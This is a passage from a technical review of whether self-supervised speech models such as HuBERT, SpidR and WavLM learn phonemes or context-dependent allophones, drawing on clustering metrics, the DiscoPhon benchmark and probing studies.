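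Researchers measure the boundaries themselves with the R-value, which is 100% for perfect segmentation. It penalises surplus boundaries heavily and can fall below zero.

### Findings from 2021 to 2024

The first comparisons showed that self-supervised training produces units that match phonemes much more closely than units clustered from acoustic features alone. When Hsu and colleagues clustered MFCCs, the acoustic summaries used to make HuBERT's first labels, 500 units reached a PNMI of 0.287, compared with 0.686 for the HuBERT vectors. Increasing the number of acoustic clusters doesn't close this gap.

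Wells, Tang and Richmond (2022), in *Phonetic Analysis of Self-supervised Representations of English Speech*, examined HuBERT's units separately for each broad class of sounds. The units corresponded to events smaller than a phone. Plosives, which are consonants such as [b] that block the air completely and then release it, tended to be represented by a sequence of units, some for the closure and others for the release. Such a model can have high phone purity even though no single unit corresponds to /b/.

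Abdullah, Shaik and colleagues, in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Self-supervised Discrete Representations of Speech* (2023), described each phone as a probability distribution over units. They used TIMIT, with its labels reduced to forty categories, and took the units from the codebooks of the English wav2vec 2.0 and XLSR, a larger multilingual version. The entropy of a phone's distribution would be zero if the phone always received the same unit, but no phone came close to that. The average was 3.97 bits for wav2vec 2.0, about the entropy of a choice among 16 equally common units, and 3.52 bits for XLSR.

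This figure somewhat overstates the scatter. Abdullah and colleagues pooled each model's two codebooks into one set of 640 entries. If every frame contributes one entry from each codebook, even a phone that always received the same two entries would have an entropy of one bit. The codebooks also label the output of the convolutional layers, which is computed from only about 25 milliseconds of sound at a time, so the result is weak evidence about the transformer layers above them.

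The units are not phonemes, but phones are not scattered across them arbitrarily. Vowels had more entropy than consonants in both models (4.28 against 3.78 bits in wav2vec 2.0), as expected, since vowels vary more with stress, accent and neighbouring sounds. /v/ had more entropy than /f/. Phones that sound alike also had similar distributions. In both models, the closest match to the "sh" of "ship" was the "ch" of "chip", and the closest to /g/ was /k/. Across all pairs of phones, the distance between two distributions correlated at just over 0.6 with the number of features on which the phones differ.

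*Analysing Discrete Self Supervised Speech Representation for Spoken Language Modeling* (Sicherman and Adi, 2023) used the V-measure, a score that penalises surplus units. It is the harmonic mean of PNMI and the reverse quantity, the share of uncertainty about the unit that knowing the phone removes. The V-measure runs from 0 to 100, and the example with [s] and [m] scores 67 instead of a perfect 100.

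On TIMIT, the V-measure between HuBERT's units and phonemes was 42.5 with 50 units, 45.5 with 100, 46.6 with 200 and 43.3 with 2,000, while MFCC clusters stayed near 9. The fall at 2,000 shows that most of the extra units duplicated others instead of separating more phonemes. Sicherman and Adi suggest that a phoneme gets different units in different contexts. HuBERT's units had a V-measure of 0.7 to 5.2 for speaker identity, compared with 9 to 14 for the MFCC clusters. So HuBERT had largely removed speaker identity from its units, which the theory of natural latents does not guarantee.

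In *Improving Spoken Language Modeling with Phoneme Classification*, Poli, Chemla and Dupoux (2024) clustered vectors from the eleventh layer of the standard HuBERT into 500 units. For comparison, they trained a copy of the network further on 100 hours of speech with a phoneme label on every frame, then clustered its vectors in the same way.

| 500 units from | PNMI | Phone purity | Cluster purity |
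| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HuBERT | 0.669 | 0.685 | 0.093 |
| HuBERT trained further on phoneme labels | 0.846 | 0.858 | 0.131 |

In the original HuBERT, the most common unit for a phoneme covers on average only 9% of its frames, a measure called cluster purity. A low value is expected with 500 units and forty phonemes, because an even split across 12.5 units per phoneme would give 8%. Even a network trained with a phoneme label for every frame reaches only 13%, because its vectors are also divided into 500 clusters. Cluster purity at this setting therefore depends more on the number of clusters than on the network.

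The second row also gives a realistic upper limit for PNMI. A typical phoneme lasts about four frames, and the first and last often contain part of a neighbouring phoneme, so some frames have no clearly correct label. If 0.846 is about what a network can reach with full supervision, HuBERT's 0.669 without supervision is better than it looks against the theoretical maximum of 1.

### DiscoPhon

All of these studies used English, and most of the networks had been trained on English audiobooks. None gave a model about as many units as the language has phonemes and then required a one-to-one match. *DiscoPhon* (Poli, Khentout and colleagues, 2026) does both. The benchmark, released in March 2026, puts a model in the position of a linguist who arrives in a new community and has to work out which sounds the language distinguishes.

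The benchmark covers twelve languages. Developers may use German, Swahili, Tamil, Thai, Turkish and Ukrainian to adjust their systems, and the final test is on Basque, English, French, Japanese, Mandarin and Wolof. The inventories range from 27 phonemes in Turkish to 42 in Japanese and Mandarin. For each language, a system gets ten hours of read speech without transcripts. Before this, it must not have been trained on any of the twelve languages, which rules out the standard HuBERT and nearly every other well-known model because they were trained on English. The final scores use two more hours per language, from speakers who do not appear in the first ten.

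The benchmark has two tracks:

- In the many-to-one track a system produces 256 units. The scoring program translates each unit into the phoneme it most often occurs with, so many units can stand for one phoneme.
- In the one-to-one track a system learns how many phonemes the language has and produces exactly that many units, plus one for silence. The program pairs every unit with a different phoneme, choosing the pairing that gets the most frames right.

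The scoring program uses the phoneme labels to make these translations, so they are the best possible by its criterion. Fixing the number of units prevents a system from raising its score by adding more. The one-to-one track gives systems the number of phonemes, which is a substantial hint because, as Poli and colleagues note, even linguists find it hard to say how many phonemes a language has.

Poli and colleagues trained two HuBERTs and two SpidRs as baselines. One of each learned from VP-20, which has 6,000 hours of European speech split evenly among its languages. The other two learned from MMS-ulab, which has 8,000 hours in 3,966 languages, half of them with less than ten minutes each. They tested each model before and after further self-supervised training on the ten hours of the new language. The arrows in the table show the change between the two tests, averaged over the six test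 languages.

| Model and training speech | PNMI (%), 256 units | Phone error (%), 256 units | Phone error (%), one-to-one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HuBERT, MMS-ulab | 51.1 → 54.4 | 126.5 → 113.6 | 264.8 → 192.0 |
| HuBERT, VP-20 | 49.5 → 57.6 | 127.0 → 98.0 | 196.6 → 178.7 |
| SpidR, MMS-ulab | 58.6 → 64.6 | 84.8 → 65.4 | 142.1 → 133.5 |
| SpidR, VP-20 | 58.1 → 64.4 | 64.5 → 61.7 | 120.0 → 136.6 |

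With 256 units, the best PNMI is about 65% and the best phone error rate is about 62%. That PNMI is close to the 66.9% of the standard HuBERT on English, but was reached with half as many units, in languages for which the networks had only ten hours of speech. In the one-to-one track, no model has a phone error rate below 120%, which is worse than the 100% a system would score by outputting nothing and so deleting every phoneme.

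The vectors themselves separate phonemes well. After the ten hours, the SpidR trained on VP-20 has an average ABX error of 5.1% on the test languages, which means it places two examples of the same phoneme closer together than examples of different phonemes in about 95% of trials. Yet when its units are matched one-to-one with phonemes, the same network makes more errors than there are phonemes in the speech.

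The 62% is less bad than it looks, because most of the errors are insertions. For this SpidR with 256 units, averaged over all twelve languages, insertions account for 69% of the errors, substitutions for 28% and deletions for 4%. Out of every 100 phonemes, about 80 appear correctly and in order, roughly 17 come out as a different phoneme, and two or three disappear, while about 43 spurious phonemes are inserted among them. The figure of 80 is slightly inflated, because a longer output gives the scoring program more places to find a match.

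Insertions are the most common error because the units change too often, and the labelling doesn't penalise switching units between frames. As in the "milk" example, the error rate can be well above 100% even when most frames are right. The problem is worst in HuBERT. Its boundary scores on the test languages are near SpidR's when missed and surplus boundaries count equally, but its R-value, which penalises surplus boundaries more, is far lower. The extra ten hours of training reduce substitutions but have little effect on insertions.

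### Basque and Mandarin

Error rates also vary widely around the average. The same SpidR model has a phone error rate of 41% in Basque and 96% in Mandarin. Poli and colleagues do not explain the difference. The recordings are an unlikely cause, since those for both languages come from Common Voice, a collection of sentences read by volunteers, and their alignments come from the same project.

One plausible cause is the model's earlier training data. VP-20 consists of European Parliament speeches and includes Spanish, which has the same five vowels as Basque. It includes nothing that resembles Mandarin, which has aspirated and unaspirated consonant pairs and vowels shaped by tone. A later experiment suggests that training data matters a great deal. In *GSLM2*, Higuchi, Fizycki and colleagues (2026) tested SpidR 2.0 after training it only on English audiobooks, which breaks the benchmark's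 rule for English. Its phone error rate was 35% in English and averaged 66.7% over the six test languages, so the other five average around 73%. The English test recordings are also audiobooks, which probably accounts for some of the advantage in English.

The target inventory could be another cause. DiscoPhon lists 29 phonemes for Basque and 42 for Mandarin, including eleven simple vowels in Mandarin. Many phonologists treat several of these vowels as variants of one another, determined by the neighbouring sounds, so a model that grouped them the same way might score lower. The labels also leave out tone, which distinguishes words in Mandarin, so a system that used some of its 256 units for pitch would gain nothing. The two languages differ in several ways, so comparing them can't show how much each cause contributes.

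### How much of the one-to-one failure comes from the clustering

SpidR's phone error rate roughly doubles when it goes from 256 units to one unit matched to each phoneme. Poli and colleagues attribute this to the strict pairing rather than the smaller number of units. Several units represent each common sound, such as /a/, /i/ or silence, and few represent rare phonemes, so the pairing forces some units onto phonemes that they represent badly.

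For example, suppose half of all frames are /a/, a quarter are /p/ and a quarter are /b/, and a model learns three clusters, two that each contain half of the /a/ frames and one that mixes /p/ and /b/. If both /a/ clusters can be labeled /a/, 75% of the frames are labeled correctly. If each cluster needs a different phoneme, one of the /a/ clusters has to be labeled /b/, and only 50% are correct. The output also gains a false /b/ whenever a long /a/ passes from one of its clusters to the other.

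K-means tends to produce such clusters because it places its centroids to reduce the total distance to all vectors, which favours frequent and variable sounds over rare ones. Learned prediction heads show a similar imbalance. According to Higuchi and colleagues, more than 20% of the units that the original SpidR learned from English represent silence, and ten phones account for half of all codebook use.

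SpidR's 256 units come from its own prediction heads, while its one-to-one units come from k-means, so comparing the two tracks changes the number of units, the pairing rule and the source of the units at once. To estimate how much the source matters, Higuchi and colleagues took 128 units from the same layer of SpidR 2.0 with each method. The ABX error computed on the units was 6.75% with k-means and 5.56% with the prediction heads. This difference is too small to explain why the phone error rate doubles.

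The HuBERT model that Poli, Chemla and Dupoux trained on phoneme labels serves as a control because it is known to have learned phonemes. They ran the ABX test on its 500 units twice, first representing each unit by its centroid, which kept units for similar sounds close together, and then treating the units as bare labels. Neighbouring sounds could vary in both tests.

| ABX error (%) | Original vectors | Units with positions | Units as bare labels |
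| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HuBERT | 9.0 | 7.3 | 30.0 |
| HuBERT trained further on phoneme labels | 1.9 | 2.8 | 26.9 |

When units are treated only as labels, without their positions, those of the phoneme-trained network score almost as badly as those of the ordinary HuBERT, so a poor score on this test is weak evidence that a network lacks phonemes. Units for the same phoneme also lie near each other, which suggests that merging neighbouring units might recover the phonemes.

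Sicherman and Adi had tried this a year earlier. They made 2,000 clusters and merged them down to 50, 100 or 200 in three ways, one of which favoured combining pairs of units that often replaced each other when a program turned the units back into sound and encoded that sound again. For HuBERT, merging gave slightly better groups than clustering directly into the final number of units. The ABX error between different speakers fell from 8.9% to 6.8% with 50 units and from 7.5% to 6.1% with 200. But for an older model called CPC, one way of merging down to 50 units raised the error from 7.8% to 11.5%.

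Merging units also has limits. Combining two units discards the information that distinguished them, so it can never raise PNMI. DiscoPhon's many-to-one scoring already amounts to merging the 256 units into the language's phonemes using the correct labels. This maximises the number of correct frames, which is not quite the same as minimising phone errors, but a program that merged the units without labels would be unlikely to do much better. For the best baseline, perfect grouping would therefore reduce the one-to-one error from 120% or more to about 62%. Most of the remaining errors are insertions, which merging cannot remove.

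### Smoothing and longer units

Poli and colleagues suggest smoothing the units over neighbouring frames, which would reduce the insertions. If smoothing removed all of them and caused no new errors, the 62% would fall to about 20%. The actual drop would be smaller, because smoothing would also erase short phonemes.

No DiscoPhon result yet isolates the effect of smoothing, but SpidR 2.0 comes close. It is part of GSLM2, a system from Meta that learns to continue speech without using text. SpidR 2.0's student and teacher networks share their prediction heads, and training rewards a confident choice of unit for each frame. For the first 20,000 steps, training also rewards using many different units. This reward then drops, and about half of the 256 units go unused. On English, the remaining units last about 70 to 90 milliseconds, compared with 40 in the original SpidR and an average of 82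 for phones in the same recordings.

Higuchi and colleagues entered both versions of SpidR in DiscoPhon in November 2026, after training each on 300 hours of speech from each of 19 languages. They used the many-to-one scoring and gave the models no extra training on the test languages. The phone error rate fell from 88.6% with the original SpidR to 65.4% with SpidR 2.0, and the R-value rose from 36.9% to 60.5%. PNMI worsened, falling from 58.1% to 51.6%. SpidR 2.0's units carry less information about the phoneme at each moment but give a better transcription because they change less often.

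The improvement is smaller than this comparison suggests, and SpidR 2.0 has not beaten the March baseline. That baseline, a SpidR trained on almost the same kind of speech, had a phone error rate of 64.5% without extra training and the same PNMI of 58.1%. Poli and colleagues took their units from the sixth layer, which had the lowest ABX error, while Higuchi and colleagues took theirs from the fifth, which had the highest PNMI. The training data also differed slightly, so the choice of layer may not fully explain the gap. But if two such similar models can differ by 24 points in phone error rate at the same PNMI, PNMI is a very weak indicator of transcription quality.

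The length and number of the units also depend on settings that researchers choose. In one variant of SpidR 2.0, the pressure to use many units stayed constant throughout training. At the seventh layer, this variant used all 256 units, averaging 48 milliseconds, while the standard version used 128 units averaging 66 milliseconds. The variant was only slightly worse at grouping recordings of the same word. Higuchi and colleagues preferred the longer units because they expected them to be a better basis for modelling language, so the units come closer to phone length partly because of that goal.

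A leaderboard entry that predates DiscoPhon's release may mark a larger advance. Wizwand's *Phoneme Discovery on Phoneme Discovery Benchmark* lists a SpidR-based system called MAdaPT-FOBLO, dated December 2025, with a PNMI of 0.71 and a phone error rate of 37.7%. The two entries tagged self-supervised have error rates of 60.2% and 76.0%. These results may use different languages and rules from DiscoPhon's, so they don't establish a record, but they are a reason not to treat 62% as the limit for current models.

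### What a few labels change

Regrouping the vectors can produce phonemes only if the vectors already encode them, and probes show that they do. Poli, Chemla and Dupoux cite a phone error rate of 5.4% on English for a probe on HuBERT. For SpidR 2.0, Higuchi and colleagues report 4.3% with a probe and 35.0% when they translate its units directly. The two SpidR 2.0 scores come from different recordings and procedures, so the gap between them only roughly measures what the units lose.

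The ranking of models also depends on the measure. DinoSR, which SpidR builds on, has the worst direct translation score of the three models Higuchi and colleagues compared (45.0%) but the best probe score (3.7%). How easily a model can be decoded and how closely its units resemble phonemes are therefore different properties, and a model can improve in one while getting worse in the other.

*Phone Segmentation and Recognition through Phonological Activation Mapping* (2026) describes a method that uses labelled speech to find directions in a model's vectors that correspond to phonological properties. Cutting the labelled set from 4,620 TIMIT recordings to 18, less than a minute of speech, hardly affected how well the method recognised phones or found their boundaries. A classifier that had to learn the categories from scratch would need far more labelled speech. The model seems to have arranged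 the sounds already, so the labels are mainly needed to identify which of its many distinctions count as differences between phonemes.

Those labels can come from other languages. Ortiz Tandazo, Khentout and colleagues (2025), in *MAUBERT*, trained HuBERT further on phonetic labels from 55 languages, then used it to propose inventories for languages outside that set. They counted how often the model predicted each combination of features, assuming that frequent combinations are real sounds of the language. The 100 most frequent combinations included at least 82% of the true sounds in four of five languages, but only 27% to 39% of the proposals were correct. With the best frequency threshold for each language, 78% to 87% of the proposals were correct, and they covered 53% to 81% of the inventory. These are upper limits for the method, because finding the best threshold requires the true inventory.

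## Whether the models learn phonemes or their contextual variants

Self-supervised models divide most phonemes among several learned units. The division could be arbitrary, or each unit could represent the phoneme in a particular context. For example, /p/ is pronounced [pʰ] in "peak" and [p] in "speak". A model with a unit for every variant would have learned something about English, but it would not have learned phonemes unless it also connected the variants of each phoneme.

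### How far distribution can replace meaning

Without access to word meanings, a model cannot use minimal pairs to identify phonemes and has to rely on which sounds occur next to which. Complementary distribution alone can wrongly suggest that two sounds are variants of one phoneme. English [h] and [ŋ], for example, never occur in the same position, but they are separate phonemes.

Peperkamp, Le Calvez and colleagues (2006), in *The acquisition of allophonic rules*, measured how common such coincidences are. They took about 42,000 short utterances that French speakers had addressed to children, transcribed them as phonemes, and applied two rules of French pronunciation. One rule changes /k/ and /g/ before front vowels. The other removes the voicing from seven consonants, among them /r/ and /l/, before voiceless ones. This gave 44 sounds and 946 pairs of sounds, of which nine were true pairs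 of variants. A program then compared what follows each sound:

$$m(s_1,s_2)=\sum_{c}\left[P(c\mid s_1)\log\frac{P(c\mid s_1)}{P(c\mid s_2)}+P(c\mid s_2)\log\frac{P(c\mid s_2)}{P(c\mid s_1)}\right]$$

where *c* runs over the possible following contexts. The value is zero when two sounds have the same distribution and high when they avoid each other's contexts. With the threshold at one standard deviation above the average, the program found seven of the nine true pairs, along with 129 false ones. One kind of false match is easy to see in the *u* sound of "pluie" (rain), which occurs only before vowels, and the vowel of "peur" (fear), which occurs only before consonants.

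The method works well on an artificial language that strings 46 phonemes together at random. Given 400 or more utterances, it picked out the one true pair, and in a larger sample it still did so when 40% of the sounds were wrong. It fails on real languages because they restrict which sounds can fill each position in a syllable or word.

Peperkamp and colleagues removed the false pairs with two filters based on how speakers produce the sounds. One rejects a pair if a third sound lies between the two in place of articulation, voicing and three other properties. The other rejects a pair if the supposed variant resembles the surrounding sounds less than the basic form does. Either filter alone left six or eight false pairs, but together they removed all of them and kept all seven true pairs.

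A speech model tends to place similar sounds close together, which is roughly equivalent to applying the first filter. But similarity alone can't show whether two sounds belong to the same phoneme, since English groups together aspirated and unaspirated stops that are separate phonemes in Thai. The second filter suits rules by which a sound takes on a property of its neighbour. English aspiration depends largely on stress and position in the syllable, and Peperkamp and colleagues did not consider rules of that kind. They also worked from transcriptions in which every variant had its own symbol, which is a much easier starting point than sound.

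By 10 to 12 months, infants have trouble hearing differences between variants of a phoneme. They know few words at that age, so they presumably group the variants using some substitute for meaning. *Learning Phonemes With a Proto-Lexicon* (Martin, Peperkamp and Dupoux, 2013) proposes that they use a rough stock of word-like stretches of sound. For example, an American may end "chocolate" with a [t] before a pause and with a quick tap of the tongue in "chocolate ice cream". An infant or a speech model could guess that the two endings are variants because everything before them is the same, and unrelated words seldom share so much. The guess is less safe for short words, since "pat" and "bat" also differ in only one sound but are different words.

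None of these clues connects the stop in "speak" with the one in "peak". "Speak" always has [p] and "peak" normally has [pʰ], so no word alternates between the two. The stop after [s] is in complementary distribution with [pʰ], but it is also in complementary distribution with the /b/ that begins "beak", and if anything it is more similar to that /b/.

### The stop in "speak"

Martin and colleagues made this case the first direct test of whether a speech model distinguishes phonemes from phones. They used recordings of 26,793 English words and 9,592 invented ones, all from a single speaker, and trained two probes to sort the stops in them:

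| Sound | Group in the phonemic probe | Group in the phonetic probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| [pʰ], as in "peak" | /p/ | aspirated |
| [p], as in "speak" | /p/ | unaspirated |
| the first sound of "beak" | /b/ | unaspirated |
| other sounds between [s] and a vowel | confound | confound |

They did the same for /t/ and /d/ and for /k/ and /g/, and averaged the results. Without the confound class, the phonemic probe could succeed by labeling as /p/ any sound that is either aspirated or preceded by [s], and not represent what the two kinds of /p/ have in common.

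The probes took four kinds of input. Three came from networks with HuBERT's architecture: the standard one trained on speech, one trained on recordings of other sounds, and one with random weights. The fourth was a log-mel representation, which gives the strength of the sound in 80 frequency bands. Martin and colleagues scored the probes by how well they ranked examples of one class above another, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

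With the full vectors, both trained networks scored almost perfectly on both tasks in the transformer layers. Scores were already high within the first few convolutional layers. The untrained network did worse but still scored well above chance, so some of the success comes from having many dimensions to choose from, regardless of training.

Scores this close to the ceiling can hide differences, so Martin and colleagues then kept only the directions in which the vectors vary most. They used control tasks to choose how many to keep, requiring that a probe could distinguish consonants from vowels and stressed from unstressed vowels, but could not tell whether a sound several positions away was a consonant or a vowel. This left 16 dimensions for the speech-trained and untrained networks and eight for the one trained on other sounds. They kept all 80 dimensions for log-mel.

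In this reduced form, the speech-trained HuBERT beat both other networks. The phonemic probe did better than the phonetic one in its late convolutional and early transformer layers. In later layers the phonetic probe gradually caught up, perhaps because fine phonetic detail helps the network predict masked 20-millisecond frames.

The early phonemic advantage is weak evidence of abstraction because the untrained network and the one trained on other sounds also did better on the phonemic task. Neither had been trained on speech from which it could learn English phonemes. Martin and colleagues had expected the phonetic task to be easier, and they suggest that the speaker's pronunciation may explain the result. If this person's /b/ differed more than usual from the [p] of "speak", the unaspirated group would combine two unlike sounds and be harder for the phonetic probe to learn. Recordings from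 many speakers would test this explanation.

Another possible cause is that the confound class does not fully rule out the shortcut. A linear probe can still sum the evidence for aspiration and for a preceding [s], as long as it assigns to the confound class any sound that follows [s] without the right kind of closure. Traces of the [s] probably do reach the stop's vector through coarticulation, overlapping frames and the network's mixing of neighbouring frames, which also happens in an untrained transformer. These traces would help the phonemic probe separate the stop in "speak" from the one in "beak", a distinction the phonetic probe does not have to make.

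The labels are also open to question. English does not contrast /p/ and /b/ after [s], since there is no word "sbeak" distinct from "speak". Nikolai Trubetzkoy, a founder of modern phonology, analysed such cases as an archiphoneme, a unit with only the properties that the two phonemes share. On his account, the stop in "speak" is neither /p/ nor /b/, and a network that kept it separate from both would represent it more accurately. The phonemic probe would count this as an error, because it tests agreement with one convention, the one English spelling follows. Recordings contain little that would favour that convention over Trubetzkoy's.

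### Several clusters for each phoneme

Most allophones are less contentious. English /t/ is aspirated in "tap", unaspirated in "stop", a tap in American "butter" and often a catch in the throat in "kitten". Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Allophony in Self-Supervised Speech Models for Atypical Pronunciation Assessment*, asked whether it helps to describe each phoneme as a set of separate clusters. Their task was to judge how far a person's pronunciation departs from typical speech. They took the vector of the middle frame of each phoneme from one of two models, WavLM or the multilingual XLS-R, and fitted a mixture of 32 bell-shaped clusters to typical examples:

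$$P(x\mid p)=\sum_{c=1}^{32}\pi_{p}^{c}\;\mathcal{N}\!\left(x\mid\mu_{p}^{c},\Sigma_{p}^{c}\right)$$

Here *x* is the vector, *p* is the phoneme the speaker intended, and π is the weight of each cluster. A pronunciation far from all 32 clusters gets a low probability. The older methods train a classifier with one centre for each phoneme.

Choi and colleagues used three collections of speech by people with dysarthria, who have difficulty controlling the muscles used for speaking, and two by non-native speakers of English. The figures below show how well the scores agree with the ratings supplied with each collection, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (the same ranking). Each figure is the best result for any model and layer.

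| Collection | Speech | One centre per phoneme | 32 clusters per phoneme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UASpeech | English, dysarthric | 0.568 | 0.623 |
| TORGO | English, dysarthric | 0.682 | 0.713 |
| SSNCE | Tamil, dysarthric | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| speechocean762 | English, non-native | 0.536 | 0.539 |
| L2-ARCTIC | English, non-native | 0.312 | 0.182 |

The gain is clear in two collections and tiny in two more, and in L2-ARCTIC the new method does much worse. The mixture also differs from the older classifiers in two ways. It uses clusters, and it measures how typical a sound is of the intended phoneme rather than which phoneme the sound fits best. This second difference could matter because a badly slurred sound may be untypical of every phoneme. A simpler method that measures the distance to the nearest typical examples, without clusters, reached 0.606 on UASpeech and 0.704 on TORGO. Much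 of the gain may therefore come from measuring typicality.

A second analysis bears more directly on allophones. Choi and colleagues split the vectors of each phoneme in TORGO's healthy speech into 32 clusters with k-means, then measured how much the cluster reveals about the neighbouring sounds:

$$\frac{I(\text{cluster};\,\text{environment})}{H(\text{environment})}$$

A sound's environment is the broad classes of the sounds before and after it, such as a velar stop before and a high front vowel after. Clusters from both speech models carried more information about the environment than clusters of MFCCs or mel spectrograms. In WavLM, the amount rose steadily from layer to layer.

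Still, an environment is only a proxy for an allophone, because TORGO has no transcription of the phones themselves. For example, coarticulation makes the [s] of "soup" differ from the [s] of "seat", but a dictionary would be unlikely to list them as two allophones. The clusters follow context in general, including contexts that linguists don't treat as allophonic.

*Probing the phon\*, representations of the Mimi codebooks* (Saloev, Ballier and Pacquetet, 2026) found a similar pattern in Mimi, a program that compresses speech into discrete tokens. Mimi's developers trained the first of its eight codebooks to imitate WavLM. In two TIMIT sentences, read by 58 and 55 people, knowing the token left only about 0.3 bits of uncertainty about the phoneme, while knowing the phoneme left about 2.6 bits about the token, as much as a choice among six equally common tokens.

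They then compared the tokens that each phoneme received in the two sentences. The tokens differed more than expected by chance for 14 of the 15 shared phonemes, and the two sentences shared no tokens for /g/ or /s/. Saloev and colleagues call this a context-sensitive allophonic encoding. But two sentences provide very few contexts. For example, /g/ occurs only once in each, in "greasy" and in "rag". Each token also covers 80 milliseconds, about the length of a phone, so it often includes part of a neighbouring sound regardless of what the network has learned.

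### Neighbouring phones in a single frame

In March 2026, Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*, showed how context enters the vectors. Features such as voicing correspond to directions in a model's vectors, as Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d]*, had already reported. The later paper finds a separate set of directions for each neighbouring position. To find the direction for the voicing of the current phone, Choi and colleagues take middle frames and subtract the average for voiceless consonants from the average for voiced ones. For the previous phone they use the same frames but sort them by what came before:

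$$\mathbf{v}^{0}=\mathbb{E}[x\mid p^{0}\text{ voiced}]-\mathbb{E}[x\mid p^{0}\text{ voiceless}],\qquad \mathbf{v}^{-1}=\mathbb{E}[x\mid p^{-1}\text{ voiced}]-\mathbb{E}[x\mid p^{-1}\text{ voiceless}]$$

The model represents the current phone's voicing and a neighbouring phone's voicing along directions nearly at right angles to each other, so a change along one barely affects the other. If it used the same direction for both, a voiced neighbour would look just like a voiced current phone. The same holds for eight features and for positions up to two phones away on either side. The vectors for more distant phones are shorter, so the current phone contributes most.

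Two random directions in a space of about a thousand dimensions are almost always nearly orthogonal, so near-orthogonality alone is weak evidence. The stronger evidence is that the features keep the same relations at every position. For example, "high" and "low" point in opposite directions for the next vowel just as they do for the current one. Choi and colleagues found the separation in wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, on English sentences and on words from 95 other languages.

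The way frames represent a sound also changes at phone boundaries. Shortly before a boundary, a frame represents a coming voiced sound mainly in the directions for the next phone. After the boundary, the same sound appears in the directions for the current phone. In WavLM, averaged over many boundaries, the curves for these two sets of directions cross where TIMIT's annotators placed the boundary. There is no reason to expect this from a network that only blended a fixed window of sound, so the model seems to track where phones begin and end, even though it was trained without labels.

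This layout suggests why clustering gives each phoneme many units. If a vector is roughly the sum of contributions from the previous, current and next phones, and these lie at right angles, the squared distance between two frames is also a sum:

$$\lVert x-x'\rVert^2\approx\lVert\Delta_{\text{previous}}\rVert^2+\lVert\Delta_{\text{current}}\rVert^2+\lVert\Delta_{\text{next}}\rVert^2$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that changing the current phone from /p/ to /b/ moves the vector by 1, and that changing either neighbour moves it by 0.8. Then /p/ and /b/ with the same neighbours are at a squared distance of 1, while two examples of /p/ with different neighbours on both sides are at 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28. K-means uses only distances, so it would be more likely to group the /p/ with the /b/ than with the other /p/. Given enough clusters, it would make a separate one for each combination of phone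 and neighbours. A probe can still identify the phone, because it can learn to ignore the directions for the neighbours.

The usual ABX test cannot detect the problem either, because the three stretches of sound it compares all have the same neighbours. Ortiz Tandazo and colleagues also use an "any-context" version, in which the neighbours may differ. HuBERT's error on a test of this kind was 9.0%, as noted earlier, so context rarely outweighs the phoneme as much as in the invented example. But that figure is an average over all pairs of phonemes, and most pairs are much less alike than /p/ and /b/.

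Sicherman and Adi had earlier found the effect of context by turning units back into sound. Their program converted recordings into units, merged repeats, and stored the first snippet of sound for each unit. It then rebuilt every recording by joining the stored snippets, and a speech recogniser transcribed the result. Other versions stored a separate snippet for each combination of a unit and its duration, or of a unit and the units on either side. The table gives the percentage of characters the recogniser got wrong for HuBERT's units, with a neural synthesiser for comparison.

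| Number of units | Unit alone | Unit and duration | Unit and both neighbours | Neural synthesiser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 58.4 | 47.2 | 15.0 | 7.3 |
| 100 | 57.5 | 26.6 | 6.3 | 4.4 |
| 200 | 19.9 | 15.6 | 4.7 | 4.1 |

With 100 units, adding the neighbours cuts the error from 57.5% to 6.3%, nearly as low as the synthesiser's. The program falls back on the original sound when a combination has not occurred before, but this happened in at most 1.5% of cases, too few to explain the improvement. Some of the improvement may come from smoother joins, since a snippet recorded between similar sounds fits better where it is inserted.

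Sicherman and Adi attributed duplicate units to context because of this result, but the improvement from adding neighbouring units supports this only indirectly. If each unit already fully determined its context, adding its neighbours would not help, so with 50 or 100 units a single unit must still cover several variants of a sound. The comparison between rows is stronger evidence. As the number of units grows, a unit predicts the sound better, either alone or with its duration, as one would expect if the extra units divide phonemes by context.

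Engineers built this arrangement by hand before neural networks became standard. Their speech recognisers often had a separate model for each combination of a phone and its two neighbours, because coarticulation made a single model per phone too imprecise. The recognisers also had a pronouncing dictionary that specified which models belonged to the same phoneme.

### Using context to recover a category

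Human listeners compensate for the effect of context on a sound. In Mandarin, the low-falling third tone starts higher after a syllable that ends high, which makes it resemble the high-falling fourth tone. Listeners are therefore more likely to hear an ambiguous pitch as the third tone after a high ending and as the fourth after a low one.

*Perceptual compensation for tonal context in self-supervised speech models* (Kirby, Krehan and Gubian, 2026) repeated a listening experiment of this kind with wav2vec 2.0. The experiment used about 13,700 series of syllables made from the speech of forty people. Each series moved from the fourth tone to the third in 14 steps, with or without a preceding syllable. In a model trained only on 1,000 hours of Mandarin recordings, the preceding tone did not shift the vectors of ambiguous syllables towards either category at any layer. A second version, trained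 further on transcribed speech, showed small shifts that did not match the human pattern.

Kirby and colleagues conclude that a model can represent context without compensating for it. The additive layout described above would produce this result, since the previous tone would be in the vector without changing how the current one is represented. Probes did show some compensation in both models, but the probes were trained on tone labels and did not classify isolated syllables as people do. Tone may also be an unusually hard case, because pitch depends on the speaker, the intonation and nearby consonants as well as the tone. Earlier studies of English [r] and [l] did find an effect of context in models trained on sound alone.

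Information about words can make a model represent variants of a sound more similarly. Gauthier, Breiss and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent morpho-phonological representations in self-supervised speech models*, studied the English ending that sounds like [s] in "lips", [z] in "daughters" and [ɪz] in "cheeses". They subtracted the vector for "exist" from the vector for "exists", added the difference to the vector for another word, and checked whether that word's inflected form was among the nearest of 334,008 recorded words. With wav2vec 2.0's own vectors, this worked well for "lips", which also ends in [s], and noticeably worse for "daughters", which ends in [z].

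Gauthier and colleagues then trained a linear probe on 100 hours of speech to bring recordings of the same word together and push different words apart. In the probe's output, the choice of ending made much less difference, although the probe learned only from word identities, without labels for sounds or endings. The resulting grouping is not a phoneme, because /s/ and /z/ distinguish "bus" from "buzz". It also doesn't follow grammar, because the same shift that leads from "daughter" to "daughters" leads from "beside" to "besides".

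## Phonological features inside the models

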